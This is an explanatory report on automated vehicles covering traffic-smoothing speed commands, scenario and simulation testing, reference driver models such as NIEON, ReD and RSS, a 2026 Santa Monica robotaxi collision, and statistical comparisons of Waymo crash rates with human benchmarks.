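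The authority should also count vehicles and hard braking in every lane, because smoothing one lane doesn't help if drivers now brake in the next one instead. Close cut-ins also matter because, in Nashville, they could switch off the Toyota's controller. Its driver then had to restore the gap by hand, and a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to do that.

### Signals, speed advice and reserved slots

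Coordinated traffic signals moved from simulation to real roads decades ago. If two junctions are 400 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h, the second light should turn green 29 seconds after the first. This coordination helps human drivers as much as automated cars.

A car that receives the signal timings can adjust its speed to suit them. Suppose it is 300 metres from a light that will turn green in 30 seconds. At 50 km/h it arrives eight seconds early and stops, but at 36 km/h it arrives as the light changes. *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022) reports tests of this kind of driving with a real car on a closed track in South Carolina. The other 14 vehicles and all four junctions were simulated on the car's computer, so the experiment was more realistic than a pure simulation but less realistic than a test on public roads.

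Motorways commonly use variable speed limits, usually shown on signs above the road, to slow traffic before it reaches a jam. Stern and colleagues cite research suggesting that a successful scheme might raise capacity by 5%. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the use on a real road of software that learns its control rules by trial and error. Automated cars could make such schemes more effective, because a car that obeys the limit also slows the drivers behind it in its lane.

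Reservation-based junctions would replace traffic lights. Each car sends a computer a request to cross the junction on a particular path at a particular time, and the computer grants the request if no other car's path conflicts. A 5-metre car crossing a 15-metre junction at 40 km/h occupies it for 1.8 seconds, so cars from different directions could pass through in quick succession. In *On the Traffic Impacts of Optimally Controlled Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Zhao, Malikopoulos and Rios-Torres (2019) found "radically improved" capacity when they coordinated automated cars across a computer model of a road network.

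City streets don't suit that model well, because pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary drivers can't reserve a slot. Another problem is that a car will enter the junction anyway if the computer withdraws its slot too late for it to stop. At 40 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 21 metres to stop.

### Gaps, capacity and empty cars

The long gaps that damp waves also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. At 100 km/h, a lane full of 5-metre cars carries about 2,600 an hour with 1.2-second gaps, but only 1,650 with 2-second gaps. If 2% of cars keep the longer gap, the lane loses about 1% of its capacity. An experiment with few automated cars is therefore weak evidence of what would happen on a road where most cars are automated. Those cars would need to correct their speed faster than people do to keep short gaps without amplifying waves.

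Long gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in. At 60 km/h, a 2-second gap is 33 metres long, and the automated car has to slow down again whenever someone moves into it. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes that controlled cars respond to the traffic behind them as well as ahead, which should give drivers behind them less reason to overtake. However, it analyses a single lane and leaves lane changes to later research.

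Robotaxis have a larger effect on traffic through the miles they drive empty. Abdelhalim found, in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, that Waymo's cars had a passenger for only about 54% of 86 million miles that the company reported in California between August 2023 and December 2025. Ordinary ride-hailing cars also drive more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, according to research he cites. He told Emily Smith (2026), in *Why, Robot*, that robotaxis have to spread out from depots, while ride-hailing drivers start from home and so are already spread across the city.

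According to Hubbard, the share of miles driven empty has since risen from 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9% in the third, when Waymo drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. Waymo drove 8.2 miles per ride that quarter, 4.25 of them with a passenger. If the passenger would otherwise have driven the same route, the robotaxi nearly doubled the traffic from that trip. If the passenger would have taken a ride-hailing car that was empty for 40% of its miles, the increase is about 15%. A robotaxi ride that replaces a bus ride or a walk adds all 8.2 miles.

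Forecasts for whole cities differ. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a review of 195 research estimates, which on average predict a 5.95% increase in total driving. *SMU report suggests driverless cars could cut congestion in DFW, concerns remain* (Wood, 2026) reports a Dallas university's finding that driverless cars may reduce congestion there, but both results are predictions rather than measured effects.

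Even 5.95% more traffic can cause a queue on a busy road. Suppose a bottleneck can pass 2,000 cars an hour and 1,980 arrive. With 5.95% more, 2,098 arrive each hour, and after two hours the queue is 196 cars long and takes six minutes to clear. A speed-control scheme that raised capacity by 5%, to 2,100 cars an hour, would be just enough to prevent this queue.

A city could also reduce the empty miles by giving robotaxis somewhere to wait. In a simulation that Hubbard (2026) describes in *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*, 1,700 robotaxis in San Francisco drove 564,650 km a day when they could not wait at the kerb, and less when they could. But waiting cars take space from deliveries, buses and residents.

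### Who can change or cancel a command

A speed command to an automated vehicle affects people who never agreed to it, including every driver stuck behind that vehicle. The public authority responsible for the whole road should therefore hold the power to issue these commands, but cancelling them should be easy.

| Who | Power over the command |
|---|---|
| Traffic management centre | Sets, changes or withdraws the target speed on its roads |
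| Operating company | Switches off speed control in its own cars |
| ADS | Overrides the target whenever its sensors detect a danger |
| Driver of a Level 2 car | Switches it off at any time |

The Nashville software kept each controlled car's cruise-control setting between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. These limits prevent sudden jumps, but not a gradual slowdown to the wrong speed. If the central computer mistakenly sent a target of 20 mph to every controlled car on a clear freeway where traffic was moving at 65, the lower limit would fall as the cars slowed, from 50 to 35 and finally to 20. The cars would end up driving at 20 mph in fast traffic unless their drivers stepped in.

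For robotaxis, a safer limit would depend on the traffic around them. The ADS could reject any target speed more than, say, 10 mph below that of nearby vehicles, unless it also detects a reason to slow down. On an empty road, it would need a fixed minimum speed.

Sensor failures can cause a similar problem in a single car. Hayat and colleagues found that if their Toyota lost track of the car ahead and its software treated that car's speed as unchanged, the Toyota could settle at too low a speed and fall too far back for its radar to detect the other car again. They made the software gradually increase the assumed gap, so that the Toyota sped up until its radar detected the car.

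Each command should also expire after a minute or so unless the centre renews it, returning the car to normal driving. If the link fails, the cars stop smoothing traffic, but none of them halts because of it, as cars in some fleets do when they lose their connection. The centre can limit the harm from its mistakes by sending a new plan to a few cars first and withdrawing it automatically if drivers behind them start braking harder.

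## Testing by scenario, simulation and track

Before a driverless car carries its first passenger without a safety driver, its developer needs evidence that the car can handle a close cut-in on its own. Dangerous cut-ins are too rare to wait for on the road, so engineers stage them, mostly in simulation and partly on closed tracks.

### From a description to a test

ISO 34502, a 2022 standard on scenario-based testing, describes scenarios at three levels of detail, an approach that began in a German research project called PEGASUS. For a motorway cut-in, they might look like this:

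| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A slower car in the next lane moves in front of the ADS |
| Logical scenario | ADS at 22–36 m/s, other car 0–15 m/s slower, gap of 5–80 m, sideways speed of 0.3–2 m/s |
| Concrete scenario | ADS at 30 m/s, other car at 20 m/s, gap of 30 m, sideways speed of 1 m/s |

Only concrete scenarios can be run as tests, and the ranges contain far too many to run them all. Ten values for each of the four parameters give 10,000 tests. Adding six more parameters with ten values each, such as rain, light and vehicle type, raises the total to 10 billion.

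Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how Waymo keeps the number of tests manageable. Its engineers leave out details that shouldn't change the result. If a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it hardly matters whether the road has three lanes or five. They also run few tests on cases that are too easy or impossible. Any attentive driver can cope with a car that cuts in 80 metres ahead, and nobody can avoid hitting one that cuts in 5 metres ahead with a large speed difference, so neither case helps to separate good driving from bad.

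The engineers check that they have enough cases in between by varying the reaction time of the simulated human driver that serves as their pass mark. If a driver with slower reactions doesn't crash significantly more often in a group of scenarios, they add scenarios to that group.

### Where scenarios come from

Waymo starts by systematically listing which road users could meet within the operational design domain (ODD) and what each could be doing. Its engineers compare the list with crash databases, but police reports contain little information about the seconds before a crash. For those details, they use dashcam recordings, data from Waymo's own cars and video studies of ordinary drivers.

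Test scenarios written for one city can miss many situations that arise in another. When Waymo prepared to drive in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it started with scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona. Kusano and colleagues report that groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco. People on scooters or skateboards passed close by at speed 17 times as often in the two new areas. Waymo added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk, and someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

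Waymo's final set had over 13,000 scenarios, but road testing still turned up new ones. Waymo reviewed 419 cases in which a safety driver had taken over and simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided after another road user did something surprising. The scenarios did not cover 106 of these cases (25%), many of which involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added scenarios for all 106, but measuring how much coverage had improved would require a new batch of events.

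These tests also deliberately cover only the car's response when somebody else creates the danger. They leave out failed sensors and most of the dangers the ADS might create itself. Waymo uses other methods for those, including hazard analysis and simulations based on large amounts of recorded driving.

### How often each scenario happens

Engineers can infer little about crash rates from a pass rate unless they know how often each scenario occurs. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 cut-ins are mild, and the ADS crashes in one in a million of those. The rest are severe, and it crashes in one in 1,000 of them. A test set with equal numbers of each would produce about 500 crashes per million runs, but the ADS would crash only about twice per million cut-ins on the road. The second figure, which weights each type of cut-in by its frequency, is the right one for predicting crashes, but it doesn't show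 that half of them come from one cut-in in a thousand.

Waymo does not weight the scenarios in this set by how often they occur. Kusano and colleagues state that the set is meant to check a range of skills and that the results do not estimate a crash rate.

With plain random sampling, engineers need about 100 simulated crashes to measure a rate of one crash per million cut-ins to within about 20%. That takes 100 million runs, each simulating one cut-in. Rare-event sampling needs fewer runs because it makes dangerous cut-ins much more common in the simulation, then gives each crash less weight to correct for this. If one run in 100 ends in a crash, and each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash, 10,000 runs can be enough.

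Published gains in testing speed vary widely. Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues reported in 2018 that their method was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random sampling on a simulated highway. In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments and tested a real automated car among them on closed tracks. They reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The gain is generally larger when crashes are rarer, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

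The correction depends on the accuracy of the traffic data behind it. If severe cut-ins are three times as common on the road as in the data, the real crash rate from them will be three times the estimate, however many runs the engineers add. The method also searches only within the parameters they chose, so it can find the worst combination of speed and gap for a cut-in, but it won't test for a mattress falling off a lorry unless someone included one.

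### When to believe a simulator

Waymo runs the car's actual driving software in its simulator, with sensor data from a track, a road or a model of the sensors. A simulator can wait for each part of the software to finish, which would give the car unrealistically fast reactions. Waymo therefore adds a delay for each part, equal to the time within which that part finishes in 95% of cases on the road.

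The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same scenario in simulation and on a track. Before each new driverless launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software, using soft dummies in place of people. It accepts the simulator if the simulation produces at least as many collisions as the track and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at each moment. Both conditions favor a simulator that predicts too many crashes over one that predicts too few.

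Seventy runs are a small sample for 13,000 scenarios. Even if all 70 matched and were representative, up to about 4% of the remaining scenarios could differ, at 95% confidence. The runs are also limited to objects a car can safely hit, such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists, so they provide little direct evidence about a motorway cut-in.

Engineers can use comparisons like these to bound the simulator's error. Suppose the difference between simulation and track in how far the car misses a dummy has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres and no overall bias. A simulated miss of 50 centimetres then has about a 5% chance of being a hit in reality. To keep that chance to 1% or less, engineers should count any simulated miss of less than 70 centimetres as a failure.

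Kusano and colleagues also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software. The collision score usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group. This is good repeatability, but it does not show that the simulator is accurate, since one with the wrong tyre grip would be just as repeatable.

#### Sensors and other road users

Recorded sensor data include real noise and reflections, but they show the scene only from the path the recording car took. If new software steers differently, the simulator has to work out what the sensors would have detected from the new position. Fully synthetic data avoid this limit and allow scenes that would be too dangerous to stage. For example, Waymo repeated the entire San Francisco evaluation with simulated light fog. But if the simulated fog hides less than real fog, the car will pass too easily.

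Other road users are harder to simulate than fog because they react to the vehicle being tested. When a simulation replays recorded traffic and the software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the driver behind doesn't respond and may hit it. Engineers can use simulated drivers that react instead, but they then need to check that those drivers behave realistically. In a public challenge that Nico Montali and colleagues described in 2023, developers had to produce 32 possible eight-second continuations of each recorded scene. The organisers scored how well the speeds, distances and collisions matched real traffic. Such scores mostly reflect ordinary driving, because nearly all the data come from it.

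Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that recorded datasets contain few emergencies, which makes it hard to learn realistic evasive behaviour from data alone.

World models have the same problem. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to generate what the sensors would detect next, given how the car steers and brakes. The British developer Wayve presented one in 2025 that produces matching video for several cameras. Waymo followed in February 2026 with one that also generates lidar data and is based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. These models can produce scenes that no fleet has recorded, such as a tornado over a freeway, much faster than artists could build them.

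A scene generated by a world model can look convincing and still contain important errors. A cyclist might pass behind a van and never reappear, or a car might brake harder than its tyres allow. Engineers can check a model better by using it to recreate recorded scenes left out of its training data than by judging how its scenes look. They run the driving software on both versions and compare where it detects objects and when it brakes. They can't do this for scenes that were never recorded. World models therefore seem more useful for finding failures, which engineers can then investigate, than for proving that failures are rare.

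The global rules approved in June 2026 require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria, according to UN News. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes a framework for assessing simulations.

### Setting the pass mark

Under ISO 34502, a developer can either set a maximum rate for dangerous behaviour or require the car to avoid every crash that a competent and careful driver could have avoided. The UN regulation uses the human comparison as its general standard, requiring an ADS's safety to be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in Department for Transport, *Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

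That British consultation proposes the same standard and places it above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for a machine. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher one in measurable terms. In government workshops, members of the public found its wording somewhat ambiguous and tended to explain it by how a person drives rather than by crash rates.

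In the summer of 2026, UN working groups drafted guidance on how manufacturers should use the phrase. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, accounting for national differences. They may compare the car with a reference driver, check it against a list of good driving behaviours, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not treat any option as better by default. This flexibility makes sense while the models give different results, but it also lets a company choose the comparison that suits its car. An authority can guard against this by asking for results on the same scenarios under a second model.

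### Comparing the reference drivers

A reference driver model predicts what a good human driver would do in a given scenario. UN Regulation 157, the rules for automated lane keeping, includes a simple one from Japan. The modelled driver notices another car cutting in once it has drifted 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking reaches its maximum of 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared, after another 0.6 seconds.

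In the concrete cut-in above, the ADS closes on the other car at 10 metres a second, and the drift takes 0.375 seconds. The modelled driver needs a starting gap of

3.8 (drift) + 11.5 (reaction) + 5.5 (brakes building up) + 3.9 (full braking) = about 25 metres.

At the test gap of 30 metres, the driver avoids the crash, so the ADS must too. At 20 metres, the driver would hit the other car at a closing speed of about 30 km/h, so a crash would not count against the ADS.

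Waymo's NIEON model, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", reacts faster when a danger builds up quickly. Its reaction times are based on recordings of real drivers who were looking at the road. Waymo also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best as NIEON's response, though a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. Within each of 35 groups of scenarios, the automated driving system must have no more collisions, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury, than NIEON. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo gives NIEON a faster reaction time, which makes the test stricter.

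Waymo tested its NIEON model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in and around Chandler. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 84% (Waymo, 2022). The Robot Report gives figures of 75% and 93% on the same measures for the Waymo Driver, the company's ADS. These results support the claim that NIEON is a demanding standard for emergency reactions, but they come from Waymo's own simulations. NIEON also assumes constant attention to the road, which no real driver maintains.

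#### A model that anticipates

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a newer model called ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON models when a driver reacts, while ReD also models how the driver perceives the danger, predicts what others will do and chooses a response. Waymo (2026) adds that ReD can anticipate risks and avoid emergencies.

The modelled driver expects others to follow the rules, and accumulates "surprise" when they don't. Once surprise passes a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. In one simulation by Schumann and colleagues, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

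ReD also reproduces some human failures. In a simulator study at Leeds, an oncoming car steered straight towards the participants, and most of them crashed because they could not tell which way it would go next. ReD crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 52%. This is good evidence that the model behaves like a person, but it is questionable as a safety standard, because a machine would be allowed to crash wherever a careful person would have crashed.

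The study tested ReD in three situations that involved other cars but no pedestrians. ReD matched people's typical reaction times well, though in one version of the oncoming-car test it steered at least half a second later than they did. Waymo has an interest in the result. An earlier version of the paper, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that Waymo employed four of its authors and paid for part of the Delft research.

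#### The safe-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, works differently. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published it in 2017. It doesn't predict what a person would do. Instead it calculates the smallest gap at which a car could still avoid hitting the one ahead if that car braked as hard as possible:

gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b) − w² ÷ (2 × B)

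Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes t seconds to respond, may accelerate at a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Take two cars at 20 metres a second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, braking of at least 4 behind and at most 8 ahead:

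20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 21² ÷ 8 − 20² ÷ 16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

That is a time gap of two seconds. If the car behind can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the required gap falls to 22 metres, so most of the argument about RSS is about which braking rates to assume. Cautious values produce long gaps, which other vehicles cut into more often.

In the earlier cut-in, with the ADS at 30 metres a second, the same assumptions require a gap of 110 metres, more than four times what the Japanese model requires. The RSS gap is longer because it allows for the other car braking hard right after cutting in, while the Japanese model assumes that car keeps a steady speed. Under RSS, the ADS is not at fault when another vehicle makes the gap unsafe, but it must respond in time by braking at the assumed rate or harder until the gap is safe again.

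| Model | What it sets | Main weakness as a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model | Fixed reaction time and braking | Never swerves |
| NIEON | Variable reaction time, best of three manoeuvres | Starts once the conflict has begun |
| ReD | Perception, prediction and choice of response | Published tests involve only other cars |
| RSS | A minimum gap and a required response | Depends heavily on assumed braking rates |

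### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered a situation that these models treat differently. It had just dropped off a passenger at a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left onto 24th Street. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the street between that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, and a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact.

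Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the impact speed at under 6 mph. It says a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to a peer-reviewed company model that the post does not name.

As a rough calculation, if both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the human driver needs 1.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking 2 metres later, which is about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, and the difference matters a great deal to a child's injuries.

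The objection is that a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the girl came into view. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that a child appearing between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off time, and that models like NIEON ignore how cautious the car should have been beforehand. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than older ones but much worse safety records.

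The same calculation supports him. If the Waymo car took 0.3 seconds to start braking after the girl appeared, it would have stopped in time from 16 mph. The human driver would have hit her from 17 mph but stopped in time from 13 mph. In this case, driving 4 mph slower would have made up for the human's slower reactions.

Waymo's car was already 8 mph below the limit, but it had just turned at a stop sign and may have been speeding up. Waymo doesn't test only emergency reactions. In its earlier study of fatal crashes, its simulated car avoided more than half of the avoidable crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing early to let another car turn. The public can't tell whether the car in Santa Monica slowed for the school traffic, and Missy Cummings has called on Waymo to release the video.

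NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car used "appropriate caution", given the time of day and the children nearby. It describes double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and a girl who ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later account, based on video, instead describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters a little, because double-parked cars outside a school are a clearer sign that children may be getting out. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard, which a careful driver near a school allows for. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the cause.

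Engineers could test the disputed point by giving the reference driver control earlier. If the simulation starts as the car turns into 24th Street, with the queue and the school in view but the girl still hidden, the reference driver must set its own speed. If it takes over only when she appears, it starts at 17 mph, the speed set by the car under evaluation.

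## Measuring safety from miles driven

Nobody can rerun the Santa Monica crash with a careful human driver, but a company whose cars drive enough miles can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers on similar streets. Waymo has driven enough to make a strong case that its cars are safer as measured by injuries, but the count of deaths is still too small to support a conclusion.

### What a run without deaths proves

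Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Their simplest case is a fleet with no deaths at all. Deaths are rare and mostly independent of each other, so the number over a given distance roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of none in n miles is

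e^(−r × n).

Suppose the fleet is really as dangerous as human drivers. The further it drives, the less likely it is to get by without a death. Once that chance falls to 5%, a clean record gives 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human one. This happens when r × n reaches 3.0, the distance over which human drivers would be expected to have three deaths. At the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes

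3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial and got the same answer. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distance required for them is only 3.9 million miles.

If one death occurs, the calculation must use the chance of seeing one death or none. This chance is e^(−m) × (1 + m), where m is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, and it falls to 5% only when m reaches 4.7.

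| Deaths in the fleet's record | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

The first death therefore costs the fleet another 160 million miles.

Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. According to Kalra and Paddock, a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release.

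The formula behind those figures uses a bell curve in place of the Poisson distribution, an approximation that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate for low crash numbers. For example, the formula gives 177 million miles for a fleet with an 80% lower death rate, although even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

### Waymo's count

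Waymo's safety data hub covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. About 92 million were around Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The hub gives each result as a percentage reduction and a number of crashes avoided, so readers can calculate the underlying crash counts. For example, 55 fewer serious-injury crashes is a 94.8% reduction, so the human benchmark must predict 58 crashes and Waymo must have had three.

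| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The first interval allows for the possibility that three crashes was unusually few or unusually many for this distance. If the long-run average were 8.8 crashes, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.6, three or more would be equally unlikely. Dividing both averages by 58 gives a rate between 1% and 15% of the benchmark. This calculation treats the benchmark as exact. That is reasonable for random error, because the benchmark rests on billions of miles of human driving, but the interval doesn't account for any mistakes in how Waymo built it.

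The latest improvement in the serious-injury figure deserves some caution. In the previous update, Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes through March, a 94% reduction, which implies three such crashes, the same number as in the latest update. The rise to 95% therefore comes entirely from additional miles with no further serious crashes recorded. But Waymo grades crash severity from police reports, and if it cannot get a report in time, it marks the severity "unknown".

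A crash in June may be one of these. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped robotaxi in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If five such cases were missing, the count would be 8 against 58, still 86% lower.

The hub shows no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta through June, but its next updates will add some. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes one in Los Angeles in July. The Machine Record also lists another there in September and, in a separate entry, one in Atlanta in October. In all three, another vehicle crossed into the robotaxi's path.

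### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then makes several choices that affect the result.

A robotaxi fleet's crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, rather than crashes per mile, because a fleet records its own miles and its own involvements. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the lower rate makes it look far too dangerous.

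Waymo counts crashes involving its cars regardless of fault, and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence. The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light* describes an extreme case. In San Francisco in 2023, the fleeing car hit a Waymo and another car at a junction, then struck two people on the pavement, one of whom had major injuries. Nobody in the Waymo was hurt, but it still counts as having been in a serious-injury crash. The human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault.

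NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The estimate is national, and the share may differ between cities. Without the correction, the benchmark would predict about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would fall to 74%. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction, so they are probably slightly too low.

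Finally, Waymo weights the benchmark by location. Its cars spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more often per mile, so it gives the human crash rates there more weight. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is unfairly low for a fleet that does a larger share of its driving at night than people do.

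### The insurers' institute checks the claim

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) funded its own study and did not use Waymo's benchmark. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with every crash report that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They merged duplicates and removed incidents that occurred off public roads, occurred under manual control or were not actually crashes, which left 736 crashes.

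Many of the reported incidents were trivial, since companies then had to report almost any contact. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Two of the three had to agree. They judged 159 incidents to be at least possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. That is 1.28 per million miles over 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

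| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | All crashes, compared with people | Injury crashes, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 71% lower | 77% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3% higher | None, with 0.8 expected |

The Austin figure means very little. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance and Waymo had two. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, according to the hub.

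Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the small reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that police records in California systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The injury column supports this explanation, because fewer injury crashes are missing from the records and San Francisco's reduction in them is similar to those in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

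The two studies' estimates of the injury crash rate in San Francisco still differ widely. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes still leaves its figure at about 4.6. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo hardly drove, while Waymo's is weighted towards the busiest parts of the city. Waymo's weighting better matches where its cars drive, but it makes the 90% reduction the hub reports for San Francisco depend heavily on a statistical model of where crashes happen.

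#### How much rests on judgement

The weakest point of the IIHS method is its use of a "reasonable person" standard to judge which crashes were reportable. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable. If the same share of Waymo's 308 driverless crashes in that group involved police, and police filed a report on each of those, Waymo would have 113 crashes instead of 64. Its rate would still be 44% lower than the human rate, instead of 68% lower. This assumption is harsh because an officer at the scene often writes no report.

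The injury result also leaves out seven crashes where no one knows whether anyone was hurt. Counting all seven as injury crashes would lower the reduction from 81% to 72%.

Some of the smaller categories show no clear benefit. Waymo's cars were in three reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but three is too few to conclude anything. The hub, which covers over five times as many miles, lists nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected.

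### Insurance claims and types of crash

Insurance claims provide a measure of safety that doesn't depend on police records. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo studied the claims that other people made against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study found nine claims for property damage and two for injury, rates 88% and 92% below those for human drivers in the same areas.

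A claim usually means that somebody thinks Waymo owes them money, so these numbers reflect fault more closely than the crash counts do. The study also compared Waymo with recent car models, which have better safety equipment, and still found reductions of 86% and 90%. However, there were only two injury claims, so the confidence interval is wide, from about 71% to 99%, and injury claims can take years to arrive.

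*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines what kinds of crashes driverless cars have. This doesn't require mileage data, so the study can cover every company that reports to NHTSA. Jang used a language model to sort the written crash descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes, then compared each category's share of crashes in the two datasets.

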